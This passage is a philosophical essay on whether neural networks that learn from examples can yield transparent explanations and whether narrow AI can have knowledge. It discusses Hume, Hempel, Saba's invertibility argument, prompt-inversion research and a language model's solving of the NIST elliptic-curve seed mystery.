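# Can machine learning from examples yield transparent explanations, and can narrow AI know anything?

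## What are the two questions, and what do their terms mean?

In machine learning, engineers fit a program to examples instead of writing out its rules. Neural networks, the dominant kind of machine learning system, sort photographs, read X-rays, drive cars and play board games, often very well. Yet even the people who train them usually struggle to say how a given input led to a given output. This has led to two philosophical questions. The first is whether systems that learn from examples can give transparent explanations. Holmberg (2022), in *Towards Benchmarking Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, argues that neural networks cannot explain their decisions in a form that is valid for humans, because they learn by statistical induction and cannot reason or understand. The second, which the philosophers Demin and Frolov (2022) ask in *Machines and Human Epistemology*, is under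 what conditions we could say that a system skilled at one task knows anything.

One example illustrates both questions. Suppose engineers train a neural network on many thousands of photographs, each labelled by a person as, for example, "cat", "dog" or "teapot". When they give it a new photograph of a cat on a mat, it outputs "cat". Why did it output that label, and does it know that there is a cat?

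### How the network learns

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers that record how much red, green and blue each point contains. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers, each made of many small units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, applies a simple non-linear function (a common one turns negative totals into zero) and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer produces one number per label. The program converts these numbers into probabilities and outputs the most probable label. The weights and constants are the network's parameters.

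Training sets the parameters. They start out random, so the first outputs are no better than guesses. For each training photograph the program measures an error E, commonly as −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If a picture of a cat gets "cat" with a probability of 0.1, the error is about 2.3; at 0.9 it is about 0.1. The program then works out, for every parameter w, whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and moves w a short way in the direction that lowers it:

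w_new = w_old − η × ∂E/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. After many passes through the photographs, the errors become small, without anyone writing down what a cat is.

Engineers then test the network on pictures that they kept out of training. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) describes a medical network of this general design, which sorts mammograms by breast density. Its makers used 41,479 images for training and 8,977 for testing. In testing, its output matched the experts' assessment 77% of the time when sorting into four categories and 87% when sorting into two.

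All of this is inductive learning: the program fits a general function to a finite set of examples and then applies it to new cases. The examples alone never determine the function. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with a small puzzle. An unknown function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range, and we have seen it map 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people will guess that it maps 0 to 0, because f(x) = x fits. But x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with arithmetic that wraps round at 19, fits the three observations just as well and maps 0 to 9. Of the 19¹⁶ functions (about 288 quintillion) that agree with the observations, exactly as many map 0 to 0 as map it to 9, or to any other number in the range.

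A learner that beats chance must favour some functions over others before it has any data. Researchers call this preference an inductive bias. In an image network, part of it lies in the design. Many such networks apply the same small pattern detector at every position in the picture, so an ear in the left corner counts for much the same as an ear in the right. Engineers choose a bias when they choose a type of model, and relative to that choice some methods are better than others. Some writers have concluded instead that all learning methods are equally good, since their errors come out the same on average over every possible way of labelling the world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) reply in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* that counting all those possible worlds as equally likely already assumes that learning is impossible.

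A much older problem underlies the puzzle. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), David Hume asked why we expect the next loaf of bread to nourish us when all we know is that past loaves did. The inference seems to assume that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, calls the Uniformity Principle. Pure reasoning cannot support this principle, because we can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature will change. Experience cannot support it either, because arguing that the principle will hold in future since it has held so far already assumes the principle. Hume concluded that we make the inference out of habit, not because any argument supports it. The engineers in the cat example are in the same position when they expect new photographs of cats to resemble the old ones.

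Hume's problem is whether we have a reason to trust the label a network gives to a new photograph. It applies equally to a child who has learned the word "cat" from a picture book. Whether anyone can trace how the network arrived at the label is a separate question, so Hume's problem alone does not show that the network's decision has no explanation.

### Explaining cats, explaining a label, explaining a network

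The complaint that machine learning cannot explain can mean any of three things. The first is that a network cannot explain the things it labels. A biologist can use anatomy and evolution to explain why cats have pointed ears and slit pupils. A network that labels pictures of cats cannot, because its training adjusted it only to produce correct labels. This limitation is real but fairly harmless, since a thermometer does not explain fevers either. Holmberg's argument relies on a limitation of this sort. Holmberg adopts the deductive-nomological account, in which a scientific explanation deduces an event from at least one general law and the particular conditions. A network trained on pictures and labels contains no theory that could supply the law.

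We can also ask about a single decision, such as why a network labelled this photograph "cat". An answer would mention things in the picture and what the network did with them, and it could be a good answer even if it taught us nothing about cats. Holmberg tested several post hoc explanation methods, which people apply after training to a model that wasn't built to be readable. The ones Holmberg tested highlight the parts of a picture that mattered most to the output. In one case, a network called ResNet50 labelled a picture of a Komodo dragon as a kind of snake, with a probability of 24%, and the highlighting drew attention to the shape of the tail. The method only marked a region, and a person who knows what lizards and snakes look like had to interpret the mark as "it took the tail for a snake". Such an account can be plausible without being faithful, that is, without matching what the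 network computed.

The remaining candidate is the whole model, meaning the rule the network follows across all the photographs one might give it. In *Axe the X in XAI*, the philosopher Páez distinguishes explaining the model from explaining one prediction. People who want to explain a whole model f usually build a simpler stand-in M, such as a short decision tree, so that M(x) ≈ f(x) for most inputs x. The stand-in differs from f on some inputs, or it would be the same function. One can also explain a single decision without explaining the model. We might establish that the network classified this photograph by the ears and still not know how it would classify a hairless cat or a charcoal drawing.

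The two sides also differ on who does the explaining. Holmberg often claims that the network cannot produce an explanation, which is easy to grant for the cat labeller because it can only output labels. Erasmus and colleagues are talking about people explaining the network, as a biologist explains a cell. The two sides can both be right on this point.

### What "cannot" might mean

Even when people are trying to explain a single decision, "they cannot explain it" can mean several things, some much stronger than others.

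The claim that a network cannot be explained may mean only that nobody has explained it yet. When Hume failed to find an argument for trusting experience, he warned that there might be one he had missed. He therefore divided all reasoning into two kinds and argued that neither could justify that trust. Someone who says that explaining a network is impossible in principle likewise needs a reason that covers every method, including those that nobody has invented.

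Páez gives two reasons of this kind. The first is that many different parameter settings would fit the training data about equally well, so nobody can verify which setting produced the output. This looks doubtful for the cat network, because its engineers can read every parameter in a file, even though the training data alone would not have told them which values to expect. The second reason is harder to dismiss. Even with all the parameters in view, the layers mix the inputs so thoroughly that we cannot make sense of how the features of the picture relate to the output. But the argument requires this to be true of every possible method of analysis, and it may be true only of the methods we have.

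Erasmus and colleagues think the real problem is the length of the explanation. They say one can explain the label by listing the numbers that make up the picture and all of the network's weights and connections, and then deducing the output step by step. They argue that added complexity makes an explanation harder to understand but doesn't stop it from being an explanation. ResNet50 has roughly 25 million parameters. Reading them aloud at one per second, day and night, would take more than nine months, not counting the arithmetic. Nobody would understand from this why the picture got its label.

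Both sides have a point, and a shared definition helps them address the same question. An explanation of a system's output is transparent if it is true of the system and a person can understand it. The nine-month recital is true, but a person could not understand it. A neat story about whiskers might be easy to understand but false. So the long explanation does not show that a transparent one exists, and its length does not rule out a shorter one.

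### What it would be to know that there is a cat

Demin and Frolov allow that in some sense a neural network knows how to drive a car, recognise objects in pictures or play Go. The difficulty, they say, starts with propositional knowledge, which is knowing that something is the case, such as that Everest is the highest mountain or that the cat is on the mat. In 1949 Gilbert Ryle drew a famous contrast between knowing how and knowing that, which he held to be distinct kinds of knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, intellectualists hold instead that to know how to do something is to know, of some way of doing it, that it is a way to do it. The obvious objection is that a swimming instructor can point at a swimmer and tell me truly "that is a way you could swim", and I may still not know how to swim. Intellectualists usually answer that the knowledge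 has to take a special practical form. If Ryle is right, we can credit the cat network with a skill and leave open whether it knows any facts. If the intellectualists are right, saying that it knows how to sort photographs already implies that it knows that something is so.

Accounts of propositional knowledge usually start by analyzing it as justified true belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) breaks this into three conditions. On this analysis, Anna knows that the cat is on the mat if and only if the cat is there (truth), she thinks that it is (belief), and she has good enough grounds for thinking so (justification).

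The third condition excludes lucky guesses. It does not require Anna to be able to defend her belief. Most people know that five plus five equals ten but would not know how to justify it. This is one reason to keep the two questions about the cat network separate, because the network's inability to explain its label does not show that it lacks knowledge.

In the photograph example, the first condition is easily met, since there is a cat. The second is contentious because it is unclear whether anything inside the network is a belief. Some philosophers would replace the third condition, justification, with reliability, a view called reliabilism.

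A system could meet all three conditions and still lack knowledge. Edmund Gettier (1963) showed this with two short counterexamples in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, and most philosophers now accept that such cases refute the analysis. In a later example, James sits on a park bench, sees what looks like a dog in a field, and believes that there is a dog in the field. He is looking at a robot that nobody could tell from a dog by sight, but a real dog is hidden a few feet away from it. James's belief is true and he has good reason for it, but he is right by luck and does not know. The same could happen with a photograph of a room where a perfect toy cat sits on the mat and a real cat sleeps out of sight behind the curtain. The network outputs "cat", and there is a cat in the room. If James does not know that there is a dog in the field, it is hard to see how the network could know that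 there is a cat in the room.

### Narrow and general systems

The cat network is an example of narrow AI, also called weak AI, which is a system built for one kind of task. Another of Holmberg's cases shows how narrow such a system can be. Holmberg used ResNet50 with a fixed list of 1,000 labels that did not include "horse". Given a picture of a horse, it output "great dane", and it had no way to indicate that the picture fell outside its list.

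The general-purpose models of 2026 do not fit this description. People ask the same model to summarise a contract, repair a program and describe a photograph, and Ebtekar and colleagues observe that the tasks are increasingly arbitrary. Whether an argument about narrow systems carries over to these models therefore depends on its premises. Arguments from induction carry over if they work at all, because general-purpose models also learn from examples. Other arguments are less secure. Páez denies that a trained model resembles a law of nature partly because it serves a single purpose, which is true of the cat labeller but false of a general-purpose model. Demin and Frolov contrast human flexibility with networks that fail when a situation departs from the expected script. That was a fair description of the image classifiers and game players they had in mind in 2022, but someone would have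 to show that it also holds for general-purpose models.

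## Does learning by induction rule out scientific explanation?

Holmberg starts from how a neural network comes about and draws a conclusion about what it can never do. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A scientific explanation of an event deduces it from at least one law, together with the particular conditions.
2. The law has to come from a theory that evidence could falsify.
3. Training forms a neural network's function out of data and labels. Nobody derives the function from a theory.
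4. A trained network therefore contains no theory and no law.
5. So it cannot produce a scientifically valid explanation.

Holmberg demands a falsifiable theory in response to Hume's problem, wanting a mark of science that does not rest on induction. Without one, Holmberg thinks, nothing would separate machine learning from pseudoscience. The argument does not apply to all machine learning. If engineers know from physics that a spring stretches in proportion to its load, and use data only to find out how stiff it is, the fitted model is based on that theory. A large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function, so it has no such theory built in.

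In one sense, we can easily falsify a neural network. When ResNet50 labelled a horse "great dane", anyone could see that it was wrong. Holmberg even recommends the highlighting methods as a way to falsify a model. But we cannot falsify a theory behind the label, because there isn't one. So the argument depends on whether an explanation needs a law from a theory.

### Can a trained network's function serve as a law?

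The requirement comes from a 1948 paper by the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim. In their schema, an explanation is a deductive argument whose premises are general laws and statements of particular conditions, and whose conclusion describes the event. The premises must be true, and the deduction must fail without the laws. For example, we can deduce where Mars will be next year from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and their present positions and velocities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel thought such an argument gives us understanding by showing that the event was to be expected.

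We can fill in the schema for the network that labels photographs:

- L: For every grid of numbers x, the network computes the scores f(x) and outputs the label with the highest score. (Here we write out f in full, with all its weights.)
- C: This photograph is the grid x₀.
- E: The network outputs "cat" for this photograph.

The premises are true, the conclusion follows, and the deduction fails without f. Erasmus and colleagues sketch a derivation of this kind for the mammogram network, but they mistakenly include the output among the premises. The deduction doesn't need it, and an argument that assumes its conclusion explains nothing. If f counts as a law, the corrected derivation gives a deductive-nomological explanation of the label, though not an enlightening one.

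Páez denies that f is a law. Hempel required laws to be general in form and excluded any statement that merely summarises a finite list of particular facts. Páez thinks a description of a trained network is such a list, since it gives the value of each weight in turn. Hempel's example of a generalisation that is not a law was "All members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald", which could not explain why any one member is bald.

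But unlike the generalisation about the school board, the function f also covers cases that have never come up. If the voters had elected someone with a full head of hair, that person would not have gone bald, and the generalisation would have been false. If someone takes a new photograph and gives it to the network, the network will output whatever label f assigns to it.

Philosophers have not agreed on what makes something a law, and Hempel called the problem "highly recalcitrant". Under Mendel's law of segregation, each of the two forms of a gene has an even chance of ending up in a given egg or sperm cell. Biologists use this law constantly, although it has known exceptions. A definition of "law" strict enough to exclude f might well exclude Mendel's law too. In 2000 the philosopher Woodward proposed that we stop sorting every generalisation into laws and accidents. On his proposal, a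 generalisation can explain if we can use it to predict how changing one thing would change another, even if it holds only within a limited domain. We can use f to predict how changing a photograph would change its label.

### Flagpoles, birth control pills and sofas

Some deductions also fit the schema without being explanations. If the sun is 40 degrees above the horizon, a flagpole 10 metres high casts a shadow of 10 / tan 40°, or about 11.9 metres. This deduction explains the length of the shadow. We can use the same laws to deduce the height of the pole from the length of the shadow, and this deduction is just as valid, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is 10 metres high. The usual diagnosis is that the pole causes the shadow, not the other way round.

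The philosopher Wesley Salmon gave another counterexample. All men who regularly take birth control pills fail to get pregnant, John Jones is such a man, and so John Jones fails to get pregnant. The argument is sound, but the pills have nothing to do with why he doesn't get pregnant. Salmon remarked that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations".

This is a problem for the full derivation of the cat label. Erasmus and colleagues discuss such cases and reply that the complexity of an accurate network is not irrelevant in this way. That may be true of the network as a whole, but it is doubtful for a single photograph. In a network that turns negative totals into zero, many units will output zero for any given picture. The derivation includes the weights by which later units multiply those zeros, even though these weights make no difference to the label.

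Could statistics pick out what matters? Hempel allowed that a statistical law can explain an event by making it highly probable, as when most patients with a streptococcus infection recover after taking penicillin and this patient took it. Páez points out that this gets us nowhere with the cat. A reliable classifier will very probably label a picture of a cat "cat", but that only repeats that it is reliable. Salmon dropped the demand for high probability and asked which factors make a difference to it. Within a class A, a factor C is relevant to an outcome B if

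P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

Let A be the photographs, B the label "cat", and C the presence of pointed ears. Anyone with access to the network could estimate both probabilities by running it on a few thousand photographs. But people often photograph cats on sofas, so the label "cat" would be more probable for photographs with sofas even if the network did not use the sofas to classify them.

To find out whether the network relied on the ears or the sofa, we need to know about causes. Salmon later described explanation as tracing the physical processes and interactions that lead to an event, such as the paths and collision of two billiard balls. Páez objects that a neural network is a mathematical object, with no physical interactions to trace. This is true of the function, but the computer that runs it is physical, and we can experiment on it. We can paint out the ears, leave the rest of the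 photograph alone, and run the network again. If the label changes, the ears made a difference. Páez, too, thinks such "what if" accounts of explanation suit machine learning better than the ones Erasmus and colleagues chose, though he also sees problems with them.

If causal accounts are right, deducing an event from laws is not enough to explain it. It may not be necessary either. "My knee hit the desk and knocked over the inkwell" seems to explain the spill without mentioning any law. Hempel answered that the speaker tacitly claims that some law connects knocks with spills. But if the spill can be explained without stating that law, it is hard to see why an explanation of the network's label must state one. Holmberg's first premise is therefore doubtful, and so is the conclusion that a system without a theory cannot explain.

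### Prediction without good explanations

In *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations*, Habaraduwa (2024) makes a more cautious argument that does not depend on Hempel's schema. He argues that a model fitted to data gives us another phenomenon to explain rather than an explanation. Suppose a program predicts which borrowers will default by dividing them at a certain income. We can read the figure off the program, but we still have to find out why income matters. Good theories, by contrast, apply far beyond the observations that prompted them. General relativity, for example, predicted black holes before anyone had observed one.

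Habaraduwa follows the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that a good explanation should be hard to vary. In a Greek myth, the seasons change because of the goddess Demeter and a marriage contract that binds her daughter to Hades. We could replace Demeter with another god, or change the terms of the contract, and the story would explain winter just as well. The modern explanation, that the earth's axis is tilted, can't be changed so easily. It implies that Australia has summer while Europe has winter, and if that were false, no small change to the tilt would fix the explanation.

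A neural network's parameters do badly by this standard, because when a new example contradicts the network, further training shifts the weights until the example fits. However, one of Habaraduwa's illustrations suggests that fitting and explaining are harder to separate than this implies. In 1801 the astronomer Giuseppe Piazzi observed the asteroid Ceres 22 times before losing it in the sun's glare. Carl Friedrich Gauss predicted where it would reappear by fitting an orbit to those observations. Habaraduwa contrasts this mere prediction with Kepler's explanation of how planets move. But 22 observations were enough for Gauss because he assumed Kepler's laws, which left only six numbers to fit. Kepler had arrived at his ellipses by fitting curves to Tycho Brahe's records of Mars, and Newton later explained why orbits are ellipses.

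So the history of astronomy does not show that fitting curves to data never leads to an explanation. Habaraduwa concludes only that minimising prediction error "might not get us there".

### Holmberg's user study

Holmberg also asked ten people how useful they found five highlighting methods applied to ResNet50's labels. Four were students from a course on ethics and IT, four were students writing bachelor's theses on explainable AI, and two were machine learning researchers. On a website, they looked at pictures of animals and headgear with the network's label for each. They could switch between the highlighting methods and then select the ones they found useful. Holmberg interviewed six of them for half an hour each.

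The participants judged the label correct in 60% of 64 assessments of animal pictures and 55% of 115 assessments of headgear. The table gives each method's share of the selections.

| Method | Animals | Headgear |
|---|---|---|
| Layer GradCAM | 38% | 36% |
| Guided GradCAM | 35% | 27% |
| Occlusion | 19% | 29% |
| Integrated Gradients | 7% | 5% |
| Gradient SHAP | not used | 3% |

If people had found all the methods equally useful, each would have received 25% for animals and 20% for headgear. The two GradCAM methods, which Holmberg set up to draw on the later layers of the network, did well in both. With animals, people favoured Layer GradCAM when they thought the label was right (45% to 31%) and Guided GradCAM when they thought it was wrong (42% to 27%).

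Holmberg also asked participants to sort the highlighted features into those necessary for the animal's label, those sufficient for it, and accidental ones, such as a watering hole behind an elephant. Most found this puzzling or even uncomfortable, and only one was cautiously positive.

Holmberg concludes only that people perceive some methods as better than others for these everyday pictures. The study did not measure whether the network had relied on the highlighted regions, or whether the highlighting helped anyone predict the network's next mistake. It has even less bearing on whether explanation is impossible in principle. Holmberg could still have said that the people were doing the explaining if they had liked every method, and someone might still invent a better method even if they had disliked all of these.

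### Where a hypothesis comes from

A better test of the argument is to look for a system that learned from examples and produced an explanation. Philosophers distinguish the context of discovery, meaning how someone came up with a hypothesis, from the context of justification, meaning the grounds for accepting it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its tail, but chemists accepted the structure because of the evidence. Karl Popper, on whom Habaraduwa relies, thought that science advances by bold guesses and attempts to refute them. On this view the source of a guess doesn't matter, so training on examples should be as acceptable a source as a daydream.

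In *Explanatory Learning*, Norelli, Mariani and colleagues (2022) built a system based on Popper's and Deutsch's ideas. They tested it in a small artificial world of rows with six positions. Each position is empty or holds a square, an upward-pointing pyramid or a downward-pointing pyramid, in red or blue. These seven options give 7⁶ = 117,649 possible rows. Each puzzle has a hidden rule, such as "at least one square to the right of a red pyramid". The system receives 32 rows, each marked as obeying or breaking the rule, and must then mark 1,176 new ones.

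It does this with two neural networks. The first proposes a few hundred rules in words, and the second applies each one to the 32 rows. The system keeps the rule that gets the most rows right and uses it to mark the new rows. Both networks learned from 1,438 other puzzles whose rules the researchers supplied.

On 1,132 new puzzles, the system's stated rule was equivalent to the hidden one 73.7% of the time. The researchers also trained a more conventional network of similar size on the same data to mark the rows directly and write out a rule. It marked 90.5% of the rows correctly, but its stated rule was right only 3.5% of the time. The conventional network's result supports Habaraduwa's point that a system can predict well without having a good explanation. But both systems learned from examples, and the first usually found the right explanation, which counts against Holmberg's point.

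The puzzles were easy in one respect, since the researchers guaranteed that a rule existed and that the system's vocabulary could express it. The system is also only partly transparent. We can read the rule it applied, but the network that interprets the rule is as hard to read as any other. When given the garbled rule "at least one pointing up", the network interpreted it as being about pyramids, the only things in that world that point. This was sensible, but the researchers could discover it only by looking at what the network did.

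### The origin of the elliptic curve seeds

A more recent explanation answered a question about elliptic curves that people had tried for years to answer. Websites use these curves to prove their identity. Each curve in a United States standard from 2000 starts from a "seed", a string of 20 bytes that a scrambling function turns into part of the curve's definition. The National Security Agency supplied the seeds without saying where they came from. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the best story until then, that an agency employee named Jerry Solinas had scrambled a joke sentence along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". By Deutsch's standard this was a poor explanation, because if one sentence failed to produce the seed, people could always try another.

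In October 2026 an Anthropic employee put the problem to an internal version of Claude, the company's language model, without mentioning the joke sentence. It took the model less than 30 minutes to solve it, as Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*. The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator that someone had started from the computer's clock in 1997 and 1998. The generator computes each new number from the last by a fixed rule:

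X_new = (25214903917 × X_old + 11) mod 2⁴⁸

A program turned these numbers into bytes, tried them 20 at a time as seeds, and rejected any that did not give a valid curve.

This comes close to what Hempel and Oppenheim asked for, because we can deduce the seed from a general rule and one particular condition, the time on the clock. The explanation is also very hard to vary, because starting the generator a second later gives different numbers. The match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, and even if we allow a million candidate seeds for each second, the chance that a random 20-byte string would be among them is about 4 in 10³⁵.

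Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes checking the answer by writing a new version of the algorithm. Valsorda had offered a bounty for the solution three years earlier. The explanation is still incomplete because the procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as the standard contains, and nobody knows why some of them are missing.

A defender of Holmberg could reply that Claude borrowed its theories from people. Habaraduwa makes a similar point about language models, crediting their comprehensible output to thousands of years of human writing. Claude did not invent drand48, but a human detective who solved the puzzle would not have invented it either, and we know of no text from which Claude could have copied the answer. The defender might also say that Claude reasoned and did not merely generalise from examples. That seems right, but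 it concedes the point. Holmberg argues that because a network learned by induction, it cannot reason deductively. Nothing about training guarantees this, since a function fitted to examples may itself carry out deductions.

The argument now applies only to particular systems, such as ResNet50, which can only output labels. The answer about the seeds also doesn't settle whether we can explain the model that found it, since an algorithm can be transparent even if the system that produced it is opaque. Valsorda's program would confirm the origin of the seeds equally well if someone had thought of the idea in a daydream, so we can't use it to learn what happened inside Claude when it came up with the clock.

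## Does storing information across many weights rule out explanation?

The computer scientist Walid Saba argues in *New Research Vindicates Fodor and Pylyshyn*, an article for Communications of the ACM, that nobody will ever be able to explain what happens inside a deep neural network. He thinks the reason is how networks store information. A conventional program has a symbol for each thing it deals with, but a network usually has distributed representations, in which many units together encode a feature, such as a cat's whiskers, and no single unit stands for it.

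Saba's argument goes like this:

1. There can be no explanation without semantics, meaning an account of what the parts of the system stand for.
2. There can be no semantics without invertible compositionality. In a compositional system, the meanings of the parts and the way they are combined fix the meaning of the whole. If the composition is also invertible, we can get back from the whole to the parts.
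3. Composition in deep neural networks is not invertible.
4. So nobody can explain deep neural networks.

This relies on a view of explanation as "inference in reverse", in which we start from the output and retrace the steps that led to it.

### Incomes and pixels

Saba takes his opening premise from Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, who noticed that computer scientists use one calculation for two very different purposes. Given an input x that a network f puts in one class, they look for the nearest input x′ that it puts in another:

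minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Here d measures the distance between the two inputs. For a loan application, the result might be that the bank refused you because you earn £30,000 and would have accepted you at £45,000. Most people would call that an explanation. For a photograph, the result is usually an adversarial example, a picture that looks unchanged to us but gets a different label. Sometimes changing one pixel is enough. Being told the colour of one pixel wouldn't make anyone feel they understood why a network labelled a photograph as a building.

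Since the calculation is the same, Browne and Swift conclude that the difference lies in what the numbers mean to us. We know what an income is and why a bank would care about it.

Browne and Swift allow that networks might be explainable. Units deeper in a network might respond to things we have words for, and we could then explain a label in terms of those units. In their invented example, hidden neuron 41435 generally responds to hubcaps. The network labelled a picture "building" because this neuron's output was 0.32. If the output had been 0.87, the label would have been "car". For Browne and Swift, whether a neuron means "hubcap" depends on how reliably its activity correlates with hubcaps. They leave open whether real networks contain enough neurons like this. Their notion of meaning does not require inverting anything, so Saba needs another source for that requirement.

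### John loves the girl

He finds it in Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They considered whether the human mind works like a network of simple connected units, and observed that no native speaker understands "John loves the girl" without also being able to understand "the girl loves John". They called this systematicity. Someone who learned English by memorising a phrase book could easily know one sentence and not the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained systematicity by proposing that the two thoughts are made of the same parts in a different arrangement.

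They compare two machines that infer A from "A and B". One writes the expression "A&B" on a tape and follows a rule that turns anything of the form P&Q into P. The symbol "A" is literally a part of "A&B". The other machine is a network with one node for "A and B" and another for "A", and activity in the first excites the second. No part of the "A and B" node means A. Spreading that node over many units would not change this, because the units would be parts of the node but would have no meanings of their own.

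Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind is not such a network at the level where it represents the world. They accepted that a network could run a system of symbols, much as the electronics in a computer run a program. Queloz (2025) points out in *Explainability Through Systematicity* that the debate was about whether networks account well for systematicity and whether they would have to process symbols to do so, not about whether a network could be systematic in principle.

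This may not support Saba's second premise. Fodor and Pylyshyn require the meaning of a whole to be a function of the meanings of its parts and their structure, but that function need not have an inverse. Arithmetic is compositional because the value of "3 + 4" depends only on 3, 4 and the plus sign, yet we can't work out from the value 7 whether we started with 3 + 4 or 5 + 2. Saba could reply that he means the written expression "3 + 4", in which the parts are still visible. But then he is only asking that the system keep the parts somewhere, and a network might do that.

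Fodor and Pylyshyn's reasoning may even count against Saba. They infer structured representations from systematic behaviour, and language models now behave fairly systematically. Saba had argued that a network would in theory need infinitely many examples to learn even a simple pattern such as "someone likes something". Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, report that about 67% of the sentences written by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared. Language models are not perfectly systematic, since misspellings or a change of tone can still alter their behaviour unexpectedly. But anyone who accepts Fodor and Pylyshyn's inference should expect these models to contain meaningful parts, which an explanation would need.

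Saba also writes that their criticism "has never been answered", but people have at least tried to answer it. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) replied that researchers had already made many attempts to build structured representations in networks, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement.

### The neuron with output 0.87

To show that networks cannot be inverted, Saba returns to the hubcap neuron. Suppose it has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, with weights w₁ and w₂, and turns negative totals into zero. Its output is

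max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

We cannot work out the other four numbers from the output of 0.87 alone, because infinitely many combinations would produce it. Saba calls this decomposition "undecidable", but that word usually means that no algorithm can settle a question. The problem here is that there are too many answers.

However, two of the four numbers are not unknown, because engineers can read the trained weights. Say they are 0.5 and 0.3. Then

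0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂ = 0.87

Many pairs of inputs still satisfy this, such as 1.5 and 0.4, or 0.9 and 1.4. On a graph, the solutions form a straight line. If the output were 0, they would fill half the graph, since every total of zero or less gives an output of 0.

This freedom remains only for someone who sees just the output. The computer has to calculate x₁ and x₂ from the photograph before it can get 0.87, and engineers can save those values. If they were 1.5 and 0.4, the first contributed 0.75 and the second 0.12. Engineers can trace the calculation back to the pixels this way, one layer at a time. A neuron that detects hubcaps has to respond in much the same way to many different hubcaps, so it is not a defect that other photographs would also have produced 0.87.

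Saba contrasts networks with symbolic programs in two later papers, *Towards Explainable and Language-Agnostic LLMs* (2023) and *Reinterpreting ‘the Company a Word Keeps’* (2024), both of which use the number 12 as an example. He argues that a network that has computed 12 cannot recover what went into that result, but a symbolic program saves the steps in a syntax tree, a diagram of how the parts of an expression fit together.

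But a symbolic program keeps a record of its steps only if someone designs it to. A pocket calculator displaying 7 doesn't show whether its user typed 3 + 4 or 5 + 2 unless it also prints the inputs on a paper roll. Saving a network's activations keeps a similar record of its computation.

Saba could fairly object that the two records are not equally useful. The roll shows a 3, a 4 and a plus sign, which we understand, while the network's record is a huge list of unlabeled numbers. This is a serious difficulty, but it is the one Browne and Swift described, of working out what the numbers mean. We would still have it even if we could run every step of the network backwards.

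### Recovering the prompt from a language model

Most large language models are decoder-only transformers. Such a model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer, it computes a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state, using only that token and the ones before it. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability one, different prompts lead to different hidden states at the last token. The last hidden state alone is therefore enough, in principle, to identify the entire prompt.

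This can be true even though Saba finds infinitely many possible origins for a neuron's output, because he lets the inputs be any numbers at all. A prompt is made of tokens from a fixed list, so there are only finitely many prompts up to a given length. If we know that the inputs to his neuron are whole numbers from 0 to 9, and that its weights are 10 and 1, an output of 12 can only have come from inputs of 1 and 2.

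The proof starts with two different prompts, s and s′. Let θ stand for all the model's parameters and r(s; θ) for the last hidden state that the model computes from s. Define

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The function h is zero exactly when the two prompts give the same hidden state. The model is built from real-analytic operations, which are very smooth, so h is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. To rule out the first case, the researchers describe one setting of the parameters that gives the prompts different hidden states. If the prompts differ at the third token, for instance, this setting makes the last position copy information from the third.

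Engineers start training from random parameters, and the chance that these fall in a set with no volume is zero. Since there are finitely many pairs of prompts, this holds for all of them together. Nikolaou and colleagues show that a step of gradient descent almost never maps a region that has volume to one that has none. The probability of a collision therefore stays at zero after any finite number of training steps.

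The theorem assumes step sizes between 0 and 1. It does not cover networks that turn negative totals into zero, because the function that does this has a sharp corner. This excludes ResNet50, and the researchers leave image transformers to future work. Someone could also create a collision on purpose, for example by giving two tokens identical starting vectors. The proof applies to exact real numbers, but computers use rounded ones.

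The researchers therefore looked for collisions in real models. They took 100,000 prompts from sources such as Wikipedia and computer code and compared the last hidden states of every pair, about 5 billion pairs. They found no collisions in any of six models. They then took the ten prompts whose hidden states were closest together, added every possible next token to each, and compared the results. By their count this gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and they again found no collisions. Rounding the weights of several models to only four or eight bits also produced no collisions.

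They also wrote an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the prompt. It needs the hidden states of all the tokens in one layer, and it works from left to right:

1. Try possible first tokens until one produces the observed first hidden state.
2. Keep that token and try possible second tokens after it until one produces the second hidden state.
3. Continue to the end of the prompt.

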